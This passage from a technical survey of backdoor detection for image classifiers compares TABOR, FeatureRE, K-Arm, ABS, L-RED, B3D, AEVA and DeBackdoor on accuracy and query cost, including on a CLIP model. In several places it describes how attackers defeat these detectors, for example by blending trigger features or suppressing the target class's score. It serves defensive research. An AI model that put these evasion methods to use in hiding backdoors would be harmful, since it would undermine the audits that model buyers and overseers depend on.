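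They therefore run the search several times and reward each new patch for differing from the earlier ones. In round i, the objective includes

−Σ ‖m ⊙ v − mⱼ ⊙ vⱼ‖₂, summed over the earlier rounds j = 1, …, i − 1.

Because of the minus sign, a greater distance lowers the objective. Repeating an old patch gives a distance of 0, while two patches that each have a norm of 4 and do not overlap are about 5.7 apart. The formula compares patches pixel by pixel, so the same sticker in a new place counts as different. If a trigger works anywhere in the image, some rounds might therefore return the same pattern in a new place.

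More candidates make the search more likely to find the trigger, but also produce more irrelevant patches. Clean classifiers also have patches that change their labels, and without a search for each class, the defender can't compare mask sizes across classes to find an outlier. Hu and colleagues instead compare models with one another. They describe each model's candidates by their shape, colour and number of pieces, and by how they affect the classifier's internal outputs, then train a second network on these descriptions to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

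This second network needs a collection of models already labelled as clean or backdoored. IARPA's competition provides such collections, but someone who has bought a single classifier would have to train many similar ones, with and without backdoors. Hu and colleagues report substantially better detection on their own models and on the competition's models, and IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* notes that the topological and diversity terms both contributed.

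A detector that learns from examples may also fail on unfamiliar attacks. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested two other detectors of this type on 20 classifiers backdoored with WaNet, the attack that warps the whole image. ULP flagged one of the 20. The other detector flagged 16, but also flagged four of 20 clean models. The researchers attribute these results to how heavily the detectors depend on the models they learned from.

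### Sunglasses, bullet holes and a rainbow

Three of the nine triggers in Xiang and colleagues' 2020 paper conflict with one or more of these assumptions:

- sunglasses are compact and in one piece, but they cover the eyes, which a face recogniser probably needs, so R₃ counts against them;
- bullet holes are in several pieces, which both R₂ and the topological loss penalise;
- a rainbow is a single piece, which the topological loss accepts, but its size and long border make it expensive under R₁ and R₂.

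Xiang and colleagues did not run TABOR on any of their attacks because they considered Neural Cleanse, which makes fewer assumptions, a more general method for comparison. Neural Cleanse missed all three of these backdoors, most likely because each had only one source class. TABOR also looks for a patch that works on every class, so it would probably have missed them too, whatever the shape of the patches.

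The defender only needs to find a patch that works, not recover the whole trigger. Xiang and colleagues' own search used a solid square in the top left corner, which satisfies nearly every assumption in TABOR and in the topological loss. It found effective patterns in all three classifiers, though the evidence for the sunglasses is weaker because the search had so few images.

A penalty on the number of pieces therefore does little harm as long as one piece works by itself. The defence would have more difficulty with a network that responded only to all the pieces together, or with a trigger fixed over the middle of the object. The triggers in these three attacks varied in position, but a fixed trigger can stop working when it moves, so there might be no effective patch near the edge.

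### Triggers that are not patches

Some backdoors respond to a change in the whole image. A mask and a pattern describe such changes badly:

- A filter changes nearly every pixel. One that darkens the image by a fifth is equivalent to a black pattern with a mask of 0.2 everywhere, but on a 32 × 32 image this mask has a size of 205, nearly 13 times that of a 4 × 4 patch.
- A warp moves parts of the picture, so the new value of each pixel depends on what was next to it. No single pattern gives the right values for every image.
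- An input-dependent trigger differs from one image to the next, so a pattern that works on one image may fail on others.

A search may still find a small patch that happens to work, as Tao and colleagues' search did on four WaNet models. More seriously, it may find an effective patch for the wrong class.

In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with InverTune, the defence for CLIP models. InverTune first identifies the target class by optimising a small patch and recording which class the model then chooses most often. The researchers took a backdoored CLIP model with "banana" as its target and a local patch as its trigger, then built a version with the same target but a trigger spread over the whole image.

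| Planted trigger | Class InverTune identified | Share of images its patch sent there |
|---|---|---|
| Local patch | Banana | 76.3% |
| Whole image | Screen | 73.0% |

The two percentages are almost the same, so a defender would have had no reason to trust the wrong answer less. The mistake also made the repair much less effective. The trigger worked on 93.8% of images before the defence and 72.6% after it. When the researchers gave InverTune the correct target and changed nothing else, the success rate fell to 3.5%.

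InverTune made a similar error on BadVision, an attack that also spreads its trigger over the image. It identified the target class as "maraca" when it was actually "mushroom". Only 8.7% of images were labelled "maraca", a much weaker signal than in the earlier case, and a cautious defender might have noticed. Both results come from a team proposing a rival defence, and each concerns a single model, but the banana experiment isolates the cause well.

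A further experiment suggests how closely a search has to match the trigger. Wang, Cai and colleagues took one CLIP model with a local trigger and one with a global trigger. On each model, they tested a 32 × 32 patch in the centre of the image and a faint disturbance of the whole image. They optimised each change to move the model's internal representation as far as possible, without specifying a class, and ranked 1,000 classes by how much their probability rose.

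| Planted trigger | Rank of the target with a central patch | Rank with a whole-image change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 patch in a corner | 1st | 147th |
| Spread over the whole image | 218th | 1st |

The central patch exposed the corner trigger despite being in a different place and twice as wide. For these two models, the patch's exact position and size mattered little, but the choice between a local and a global change determined whether the backdoor showed up. A defender could try both, but would still need to decide which result to believe. The experiment had no clean model for comparison, so it doesn't show how strongly some class would respond in a model without a backdoor.

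### Constraining the features instead of the pixels

Wang, Mei and colleagues looked for a property shared by patches, filters and warps. In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger has to work whatever else the image shows, so they expected some of the network's internal outputs, or features, to take nearly the same values whenever the trigger is present. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with six types of backdoor and measured the features that mattered most to each backdoor. These features had similar values across most images with the trigger, but not across clean images.

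Their method, FeatureRE, uses the mask-and-pattern formula inside the network. Write a for the features of an image, usually the outputs of the last convolutional layer. The altered features are

a′ = (1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ q,

where the mask m now selects features and q gives their new values. Almost any combination of values could change the label, so the search also has to show that a change to the image can produce them. It therefore learns a second network, F, which turns a clean image into an altered one. For each candidate target t, the search proceeds as follows:

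1. Run the clean images through F, record their features, and use the averages as q.
2. Put q into the features of clean images and measure how far the rest of the classifier is from choosing t.
3. Adjust F and the mask in turn to reduce this loss, penalising three things: altered images that differ too much from the originals, selected features that vary too much between altered images, and a mask that selects more than about 5% of the features.
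4. Repeat until the set number of rounds is complete, and flag t if the recovered trigger works on more than 80% of images.

F can learn a patch, a filter or a warp, so the defender doesn't have to choose one in advance. CEPA, the 2024 detector by Li, Wang and colleagues, also constrains the features. It requires them to shift in the same direction for every image, whereas FeatureRE requires a small set of them to end up with the same values.

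Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with TABOR and with K-Arm, the detector built on Neural Cleanse. They used 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers for each type of trigger and ten clean images per class.

| Trigger | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Filter | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
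| Different for each image | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

For each type of trigger, TABOR also flagged three of 20 clean classifiers, FeatureRE one and K-Arm none. TABOR therefore flagged warped models no more often than clean ones, so its alarms are no evidence of this attack. FeatureRE had no advantage on patches, where K-Arm was slightly more accurate because it raised no false alarms. At least for these networks, FeatureRE's greater generality lowers accuracy only slightly on patches and helps a great deal with other triggers.

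FeatureRE's accuracy drops markedly with fewer than ten clean images per class. It works best at the last convolutional layer, where its accuracy averaged 94.75% over the four types of trigger, compared with 86.5% at the ninth. The reported attacks affect every class, so they don't show how well the method handles partial backdoors.

An attacker who knows the method can also weaken it. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers to mix the trigger's features with those of ordinary images, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The mixing also reduced the classifiers' accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%. The researchers regard this as support for their claim that a successful backdoor needs separate features. But a trigger that works on 93.7% of images is still a serious threat, and a defender with no clean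 classifier for comparison would not know that accuracy had fallen by seven percentage points. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights.

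## Finding the target and source classes at an affordable cost

Neural Cleanse runs one search per candidate target class and requires a patch that converts images of all the other classes. A partial backdoor doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose a ten-class model has a trigger that makes it classify only cats as dogs. When the defender tests "dog", only a ninth of the clean images show cats, so the trigger converts about 11% of the images, far short of the required 99%. The search has to enlarge the patch until it also works on the eight other classes, and "dog" may then need as large a patch as any clean class. The defender then sees nothing unusual, unless the trigger happens to affect classes that the attacker never poisoned.

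The obvious remedy is to search each pair of source and target classes separately, but the number of pairs makes this difficult. Wang and colleagues detected a backdoor this way in one MNIST classifier with a single source class.

### Counting the searches

For a model with N classes, a detector needs N searches to check every target class, or N(N − 1) to check every pair of source and target classes. Trying several patch widths as well, as the MAMF search does, multiplies the number of searches again.

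| Classes | Searches by target | Searches by pair | By pair, with five patch widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 450 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 | 8,224,030 |

The last row corresponds to the size of the YouTube Face model. Searching by target took Wang and colleagues an average of 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. If each pair took as long, searching all pairs would take about 278 days. For the larger face recognisers backdoored with the Trojan Attack, even a full search by target could take 17 days.

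Searching by pair takes N − 1 times as many searches as searching by target, but each search uses fewer images. With n clean images per class, one pass covers n images in a search by pair and (N − 1)n in a search by target, so one pass in every search adds up to N(N − 1)n images either way. However, a patch can easily convert a handful of images from one class by chance, so searching by pair needs more images per class to be reliable, which increases the computation.

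Wang and colleagues estimate that searching by pair takes N times as much computation, and suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce this factor to log N, but they don't describe or test one. It isn't obvious how it would work, since grouping the source class with other classes recreates the original problem on a smaller scale.

### Stopping most searches early

For models with many classes, Wang and colleagues save time by abandoning most searches early. They observed that the search finds a rough patch within a few iterations and spends the rest of its time refining it. Early stopping uses the rough patches to decide which classes deserve a full search:

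1. Run the search for every class, and after each iteration rank the classes by mask size, smallest first.
2. Compare the top 100 with the top 100 from the previous iteration. Stop once the two lists have shared more than 50 classes for ten iterations in a row.
3. Complete the search for the current top 100, and for another 100 classes chosen at random.
4. Apply the outlier test, using the random classes to estimate how much mask sizes normally vary.

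The random classes are necessary because the top 100 all have small masks, so they are a poor guide to what is normal.

On the YouTube Face model, the first stage took 35 minutes and the full searches another 44, so the total fell from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The target class's anomaly index barely changed (from 3.91 to 3.92), and the number of clean classes flagged fell from 23 to 9.

The shortlist can miss the target class. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, give an example from IARPA's competition, a 14-class model whose trigger works on every class. After ten steps, the target's patch was still larger than most of the others, so a shortlist of five left it out. They also sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the competition's first four rounds. After two rounds of optimisation, the true target had the smallest patch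 in only 60% to 70% of them. Running every search for longer would help, but would use up the time early stopping is meant to save.

### K-Arm and the choice of the next search

Shen and colleagues' method, K-Arm, never permanently discards a class. It treats the choice of what to search next as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull of an arm reveals a little about one machine, and the gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that may be better.

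In K-Arm, an arm is one possible search. There are N arms for backdoors that work on every class and N(N − 1) for single pairs, which makes N² altogether. Pulling an arm means running its search for one round, which ends when the search finds a smaller patch that still converts more than 99% of the images, or gives up after ten passes through them. The method works as follows:

1. Run two rounds for every arm as a warm-up.
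2. Give every arm a score based on its progress so far.
3. With a probability of 70%, run another round for the arm with the highest score. Otherwise, pick an arm at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a patch is small enough or the time runs out.
5. Conclude that the model has a backdoor if the smallest mask is below a fixed threshold, which was 300 for the competition's models.

The score rewards searches whose patch has shrunk quickly and those whose patch is already small:

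score = (first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size,

where the first mask is the first one that converted enough images, and β is 100,000. (The formula in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise shrinking, but the text makes the intention clear.) The first term matters most early on, when all the masks are large. The second takes over as progress slows.

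This invented example uses a model with three classes and, for simplicity, only the three arms that search by target. Class A is the true target. The first masks have sizes of 2,000 for A, 1,500 for B and 1,300 for C, and each round takes one unit of time.

| Stage | A: mask | A: score | B: mask | B: score | C: mask | C: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the warm-up | 1,400 | 371 | 900 | 411 | 1,100 | 191 |
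| After a round on B | 1,400 | 371 | 880 | 320 | 1,100 | 191 |
| After a round on A | 800 | 525 | 880 | 320 | 1,100 | 191 |
| After another on A | 400 | 650 | 880 | 320 | 1,100 | 191 |
| After another on A | 250 | 750 | 880 | 320 | 1,100 | 191 |

After the warm-up, A has the largest mask, so a shortlist of the two smallest would have excluded it. K-Arm picks B first, but B's patch barely shrinks, and the extra time lowers B's score from 411 to 320. A now has the highest score, and its patch keeps shrinking until it falls below the threshold of 300 after three more rounds.

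Choosing classes by score alone can rule one out too early. Suppose A had started more slowly, with its mask shrinking only from 2,000 to 1,900 during the warm-up. Its score would be 103. B's score can never fall below 111, however long the search stalls, because the second term alone contributes that much for a mask of size 900, so a search that always picked the highest score would never return to A. With random choices, A has a 10% chance of being selected in each round and an 88% chance of being selected at least once in 20 rounds. If its mask then shrank to 1,100, its score would rise to 391, which is high enough to compete with the others.

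This protection weakens as the number of arms grows. With 1,000 arms, a random choice picks a particular one only about once in 3,300 rounds. The warm-up also requires a lot of computation, since it covers every arm. Shen and colleagues therefore screen the arms beforehand. They can do this because poisoned images still show most of the original object, so the network learns to associate the object slightly with the target class. The target's raw score therefore tends to rank high even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a target class only if it ranks in the top quarter on at least 65% of all clean images, and a source-target pair only if the target does so on at least 90% of the source images. The screening runs the classifier only once on each image. For ImageNet, it reduced 1,000 candidate targets to 20.

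K-Arm's final addition deals with natural triggers. If two classes look alike, a small patch can usually turn either into the other, whereas a planted trigger works in only one direction. For each promising pair, K-Arm therefore also searches in the opposite direction and divides the first score by the second. A pair that scores 750 one way and 75 the other has a ratio of 10, while a pair that scores 500 and 450 has a ratio of 1.1.

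### K-Arm's accuracy and speed

The main test used models from the first four rounds of IARPA's competition. The table averages rounds 2 to 4, where the models had more classes and some backdoors were partial. The Neural Cleanse figures are approximate and come from the text of Shen and colleagues' paper.

| Method | Models judged correctly | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | 32,000 |
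| Neural Cleanse with early stopping | 55% | 3,467 |
| TABOR | 58% | over 30,000 |
| K-Arm, bandit only | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm with screening | 78% | 139 |
| K-Arm with screening and the two-way check | 90% | 278 |

The bandit alone was 24 percentage points more accurate than early stopping and took half the time, which is good evidence against committing to a shortlist. Screening provided most of the further gain in speed, and the two-way check provided most of the further gain in accuracy. The lower scores are worse than they look, because a detector that called every model clean would have been right more than half the time. About half of the competition's models were clean, and Shen and colleagues left out the backdoored models with filter triggers.

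K-Arm's partial search gives better results than an exhaustive one. Shen and colleagues explain that an exhaustive search also optimises patches for clean classes until it finds small natural triggers, which raise false alarms. K-Arm stops optimising for most clean classes before their patches get that small.

K-Arm saved more time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On seven clean models and seven whose triggers worked on every class, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model and judged 71% correctly, while K-Arm with screening took under four minutes and made no mistakes. On six models with partial backdoors, K-Arm with all its additions took a little over an hour per model and again made no mistakes, while Neural Cleanse was too slow to finish the test. These samples are small. The competition's hidden test models provide stronger evidence because Shen and colleagues couldn't see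 which had backdoors. K-Arm came first in two of the four rounds and second in the other two.

Even with K-Arm, the true target never ended up with the smallest patch in about 10% of the sampled backdoored models. Choosing its fixed threshold on mask size also requires suitable examples. Shen and colleagues tried out their settings on 40 labelled models from the competition, but the buyer of a single classifier has no such collection.

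An attacker can also attack the screening step by training the model to keep the target's raw score low on clean images. On ten CIFAR-10 models, a moderate version of this attack reduced detection from 100% to 70%, and a stronger version reduced it to 40%. Accuracy on clean images also fell from 80.0% to 71.4% with the moderate version and 65.5% with the stronger one, which is a serious drawback for the attacker.

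### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the neurons inside the network instead of from its classes. ABS stands for "artificial brain stimulation", after the medical practice of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the response. The method assumes that training on a trigger leaves at least one "compromised" neuron, which pushes any image towards the target class when the neuron's output reaches a certain range.

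In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an output of 20 for an ordinary image. Setting it to 70, with the other neurons in its layer unchanged, raises the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the label. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run a clean image through the network and record every neuron's output.
2. Vary the output of one neuron, hold the others in its layer fixed, and record the highest score that each class reaches.
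3. Repeat this with the other clean images. For each class, keep the smallest increase over all images, so that a neuron counts only if it works on every image.
4. Rank the neurons by the gap between the class they raise most and the class they raise second most. Keep the top ten.
5. For each of these, search for a mask and pattern that activate the neuron strongly but barely affect the others in its layer. Test the patch on clean images that the search did not use.

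The gap in step 4 filters out neurons that represent ordinary features shared by several classes. A neuron that raises "deer" by 8 and "horse" by 7 has a gap of 1, while one that raises "deer" by 6 and everything else by at most 0.5 has a gap of 5.5. Step 5 is needed because a neuron may have a strong effect at a value that no real image can produce.

The running time of the slowest part now depends on the number of neurons, since one run of the network gives the scores of all classes at once. The table compares running times when both methods had one clean image per class.

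| Classifier | Classes | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 10 | 21 minutes | 23 minutes |
| German road signs, 110 layers | 43 | 26 minutes | 14 hours |
| VGG-Face | 2,622 | 5.1 hours | unfinished after 96 hours |

ABS saves almost no time when there are ten classes, but a great deal when there are thousands. On VGG-Face, it spent nearly all of its time stimulating neurons and only five minutes searching for patches.

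### How well ABS works

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean classifiers. On most types of backdoored classifier, the best recovered patch converted every test image, and the lowest result was 77%. Clean classifiers usually scored much lower, but the highest score was 80%, on CIFAR-10. Some of the patches that produced high scores on clean classifiers look like antlers and turn images into "deer". The dissertation *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* describes a later method for telling such natural features from planted ones.

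The paper's comparison with Neural Cleanse is hard to interpret because it uses a different measure for each method. For CIFAR-10 patches and faint disturbances, it lists detection rates of 98% to 100% for ABS and 60% to 73% for Neural Cleanse with the full training set. But the ABS figures are average shares of images converted, while the Neural Cleanse figures are shares of models detected. Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse detected only 40% of triggers in these tests. It detected every trigger up to 4% and none above 6%. ABS is also limited by trigger size, because the defender has to set a maximum size for the mask. With a maximum of 6%, patches recovered for triggers covering 14% of the image converted only 33% of images.

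ABS did much worse in the competition. Shen and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on ABS, found that it classified 62% to 79% of the models correctly, depending on the round. In one backdoored model, the compromised neuron ranked 134th, so a search based on the top ten never reached it. Choosing neurons in advance can exclude the right one, just as choosing classes in advance can.

A more basic problem arises when several neurons act together. Suppose the target's score follows the smaller of two neurons' outputs, so that both must be high to change the label. Raising either alone has no effect, so ABS misses both. Testing pairs would expose them, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave choosing promising groups to future work.

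Liu and colleagues tried to build backdoors spread over many neurons by training models with three different penalties that discourage any single neuron from reacting strongly to the trigger. They increased each penalty until accuracy on clean images had dropped by about 3% or the penalty had little left to reduce. ABS still detected all of these models, but it had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of ten. Spreading a backdoor over many neurons is therefore harder than it sounds, though an attacker might find a better way than these penalties. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues searched for patches that activated all of a model's compromised neurons at once, and the patches looked no better. A single neuron was already enough in those models, so the experiment doesn't show how well ABS would work when one neuron isn't enough.

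Partial backdoors also conflict with step 3, which requires a neuron to work on images of every class. In a small test, Liu and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, each turning one class into the next. Given five extra images per class, ABS found nine of them. But on clean models it also found a patch for "deer" that converted every test image, because a patch that only has to work on one source class is easier to find.

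### Learning the source classes during the search

K-Arm handles partial backdoors by giving each pair of source and target classes its own arm. *L-RED* doesn't search each pair separately. It looks for faint disturbances of the whole image, but its method for handling unknown source classes doesn't depend on the type of trigger.

L-RED runs one search per candidate target, using images from all the other classes, and gives each of these classes s a weight wₛ. The weights add up to 1. If qₛ is the share of images from class s that the current disturbance converts, the search stops when the weighted share Q = Σ wₛqₛ reaches 90%. A disturbance that converts only the true source classes can therefore end the search if those classes have most of the weight.

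All weights start equal. After each small change to the disturbance, L-RED sets them to

wₛ = exp(qₛ/T) / Σ exp(q_c/T), summed over all candidate source classes c, with T = −log Q.

When few images change label, Q is small and T is large, which keeps the weights nearly equal. As Q grows, T falls and the weights concentrate on the classes that respond best. Suppose the disturbance converts 60%, 10% and 10% of the images in three candidate source classes. Q is 0.27 and T is 1.32, so the weights become 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. If the shares then rise to 95%, 30% and 30%, the first weight grows to 0.62. Giving all the weight to the leading class immediately would be risky, because a class that is not a source may lead by chance in the early steps.

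The main experiment used ten clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and 60 backdoored ones that had one, three or nine source classes. A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target class.

| Search | Clean images per class | Backdoors detected | Clean models passed | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair separately | 8 | 29 of 60 | 7 of 10 | 482 |
| All classes weighted equally | 8 | 37 of 60 | 10 of 10 | similar to L-RED |
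| L-RED | 8 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 556 |
| L-RED | 2 | 56 of 60 | 9 of 10 | 155 |

With equal weights, the search detected all 20 backdoors with nine source classes, but only four of the 20 with one. Learning the weights removed this weakness. L-RED was no faster than searching every pair when both used the same number of images, as the earlier count of images would suggest. It saves time by pooling images from several classes, so it needs fewer from each.

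The paper proposes extending the idea from faint disturbances to patches by adding the same weights to a search for a mask and a pattern, but leaves this to future work. The extension may not be simple, because a search for a patch has no neutral starting point, and a random initial mask and pattern could push the weights towards the wrong classes.

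## Searching without gradients or clean images

A customer who uses a classifier through an online service cannot see its weights. They can only send it images and read the answers, which may be a probability for every class or just the winning label. An outside auditor is equally limited if the vendor keeps the weights secret. Neither can calculate how the loss changes with each mask and pattern value, which Neural Cleanse uses to guide its search. Some defenders also have no clean images on which to try a patch.

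### Estimating a gradient from probabilities

In *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) keep the objective of Neural Cleanse but estimate its gradient from the model's output probabilities. For a patch with mask m and pattern v, let F(m, v) be the classification loss on a batch of clean images with the patch applied, plus the size penalty. The defender can calculate F for any patch from the probabilities the model outputs for the patched images.

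Their method, B3D, tries many random patches and moves towards those with a low F. Each pixel has a variable a, and g(a) = ½(tanh(a) + 1) is the probability that a random mask covers it. Each colour value has a variable b, and a random pattern takes the value g(b + σε), where ε is normally distributed noise and σ is 0.1. One update has four steps:

1. Draw k random masks m₁, …, mₖ, combine each with the pattern g(b), and query the model to get F.
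2. Estimate the gradient for a as (1/k) × Σ F(mⱼ, g(b)) · 2(mⱼ − g(a)).
3. Draw k sets of noise ε₁, …, εₖ, use g(a) as the mask, and estimate the gradient for b as (1/kσ) × Σ F(g(a), g(b + σεⱼ)) · εⱼ.
4. Pass both estimates to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts a and b.

Suppose a pixel has a 50% chance of being covered, and the defender draws four masks. The two masks that cover the pixel give F values of 2.0 and 2.2, and the two that don't give 3.0 and 3.2. B3D multiplies each F value by 2(m − 0.5), which is 1 if the mask covers the pixel and −1 if it doesn't, and averages the results to get an estimate of (2.0 + 2.2 − 3.0 − 3.2)/4 = −0.5. Covering the pixel seems to lower F, so B3D raises the pixel's chance of being covered.

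The estimate is noisy because every other pixel changes at the same time and because the number of patches covering the pixel varies by chance. If all four patches had an F of 3 and three happened to cover the pixel, the estimate would be 1.5, even though the pixel made no difference. More draws reduce this error but require more queries. Dong and colleagues used 50 draws and report similar results with 20 to 100.

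With 50 masks and 50 patterns, each update tests 100 patches on a whole batch of images. The paper gives no total number of queries, but with batches of 32 images and 1,000 updates per class, for example, a ten-class model would need 32 million.

### What B3D loses without gradients

The main test used 50 clean and 150 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, with triggers of one, four or nine pixels. Three of the four methods in the table used all 10,000 test images as their clean set. The fourth, B3D-SS, is a version of B3D that uses synthetic images instead. The last column gives results from repeating the experiment with VGG-16, an older network design.

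| Method | Clean models passed, of 50 | Backdoored models flagged, of 150 | Only the true target flagged, of 150 | Only the true target flagged, VGG-16, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 42 | 148 | 136 | 131 |
| TABOR | 46 | 145 | 128 | 129 |
| B3D | 48 | 147 | 130 | 113 |
| B3D-SS | 47 | 148 | 129 | 90 |

B3D was about as good as Neural Cleanse at detecting backdoors and raised fewer false alarms on clean models. Dong and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's false alarms to faint masks that cover a large area but have a small L1 norm. B3D's random masks contain only zeros and ones, which makes such results less likely.

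Without exact gradients, B3D found somewhat larger patches than Neural Cleanse. For the nine-pixel triggers, its masks averaged 3.5 in size, compared with 2.3. It was also worse at isolating the target class, especially with VGG-16. On German road signs, all four methods distinguished clean models from backdoored ones without error, but B3D flagged extra classes in 58 of the 129 backdoored models and Neural Cleanse did so in 49.

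### Working from the label alone

If a service returns only the winning label, the defender can't calculate the loss, and a small change to a patch usually leaves every label the same. The defender can learn from the labels how to adjust the patch only when an image is close to the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change can switch its label. A search for one shared patch would have to keep many images near that boundary at once.

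Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, avoid this by treating each image separately. They look for a change μ, added to the image, that makes the model assign it to the candidate class t. A penalty on the L1 norm of μ keeps the change small. The search works as follows:

1. Take an image x from another class and an image xₜ that the model labels t. Mix them as (1 − α)x + αxₜ, and use a binary search to find the α at which the label switches.
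2. Add N small random disturbances u₁, …, u_N to the mixture, one at a time, and record Sᵢ = 1 if the model answers t and −1 otherwise.
3. Estimate the gradient as (1/N) × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)uᵢ, where S̄ is the average of all the Sᵢ.
4. Use the estimate to improve μ, and repeat.

Guo, Li and Liu use 200 disturbances for each estimate. If the model outputs t for 120 of them, S̄ is 0.2, so those disturbances get a weight of 0.8 and the other 80 get −1.2. If all 200 outputs are the same, every weight is 0 and the defender learns nothing, which is why the search begins at the boundary. Subtracting the average also removes the error in the earlier four-mask example, where a pixel with no effect got an estimate of 1.5.

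AEVA then measures how concentrated μ is. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to reach the target class should be to change the pixels under the trigger, so μ should have a sharp peak there. For a linear model, the researchers prove that the share of μ outside the trigger area approaches zero as the number of poisoned images grows. They don't prove this for ordinary neural networks, but they observed the same concentration in a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 4 × 4 trigger.

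The peak from a single image is unreliable. In that classifier, 47% of the peaks for the target class were no higher than the highest peak for a clean class. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak among the images of each source class, which the paper calls the global adversarial peak. If six images are independent, the chance that all their peaks fall in the clean range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. Assuming independence may be too optimistic for images of the same class.

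AEVA adds the global peaks over all source classes to get one score for each candidate target. It then applies the anomaly index to these scores and flags any class whose index exceeds 4, a threshold the researchers chose using other clean and backdoored models. A defender with a single model would have to assume that the same threshold suits it.

### AEVA's accuracy and number of queries

For each set of images, the researchers tested AEVA on clean models and on 60 models backdoored with a 4 × 4 square. A result on a backdoored model counted as correct only if the method flagged the true target and no other class. They compared AEVA with Neural Cleanse and with the detector from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) that uses gradients and a few clean images.

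| Images | AEVA, labels only | Neural Cleanse | *Practical Detection* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 97.9% | 91.6% | 99.1% |

Without gradients or probabilities, AEVA scored between one and eight percentage points below the best method in this test. But it is less reliable against larger triggers or several triggers than against a single small square. On the 64 × 64 images of TinyImageNet, it stopped working at a trigger size of about 14 × 14 pixels, or 5% of the image. Two triggers for the same class reduced the detection rate to 81.7%, and three reduced it to 48.3%, because μ then has several lower peaks instead of one. Summing the five largest values of μ instead of using only the largest raised these rates to 93.3% and 88.3%.

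AEVA also needs very many queries. The paper reports no total, but its settings give a lower bound. With 40 images per class, a ten-class model has 360 images to convert for each candidate target. Each gradient estimate uses 200 queries, so one estimate per image takes 72,000 queries for each candidate and 720,000 for all ten. The search needs several estimates per image. For the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, one estimate per image takes about 318 million queries across all candidates.

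The defender can avoid most of these queries by using fewer source classes. AEVA still detected most of the backdoors when given images from only eight classes of TinyImageNet. That would cut a round to about 13 million queries, which would still be prohibitively expensive on a service that charges for each one.

### Improving a patch by trial and error

*DeBackdoor* needs probabilities but doesn't estimate a gradient. It starts with a random patch. Each step changes one pixel's value, the patch's position or its shape, and the search keeps the new patch if it works better. It also accepts some worse patches, as is usual in simulated annealing, but less and less often as it runs.

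The attack success rate is a poor guide for such small steps because it changes only when an image changes label. DeBackdoor instead scores an image by d, the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. It then averages

1 / (1 + exp(−λd))

over the images, where λ sets how sharply the score rises around d = 0. With λ = 10, moving an image from d = −0.2 to d = −0.1 raises its score from 0.12 to 0.27, though its label stays the same. A very large λ would turn the score back into the success rate. (The paper recommends λ = 0.6, which can't produce the scores near 100% that it reports if d lies between −1 and 1, so the experiments probably scaled the outputs differently.)

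DeBackdoor's patch search takes 10,000 steps with 32 clean images, or 320,000 queries per candidate target. B3D would make as many queries in 100 updates with the same batch size, and AEVA would do so in fewer than five rounds of estimates on a ten-class model. On one graphics processor, DeBackdoor's search took about a minute per class for two larger networks and 16 seconds for a small one.

The table shows the share of patch backdoors detected, with false-alarm rates of at most 5%. Most of the Neural Cleanse figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers.

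| Images | All source classes: DeBackdoor | All source classes: Neural Cleanse | One source class: DeBackdoor | One source class: Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90% | 88% | 7% |
| German road signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| MNIST | 100% | 83% | 100% | 23% |

The large difference between DeBackdoor and Neural Cleanse for single source classes is weak evidence about the effect of gradients, because Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on every class. DeBackdoor can search one source class at a time, but at 320,000 queries for each pair of source and target classes, searching all 90 pairs in a ten-class model would take 28.8 million queries.

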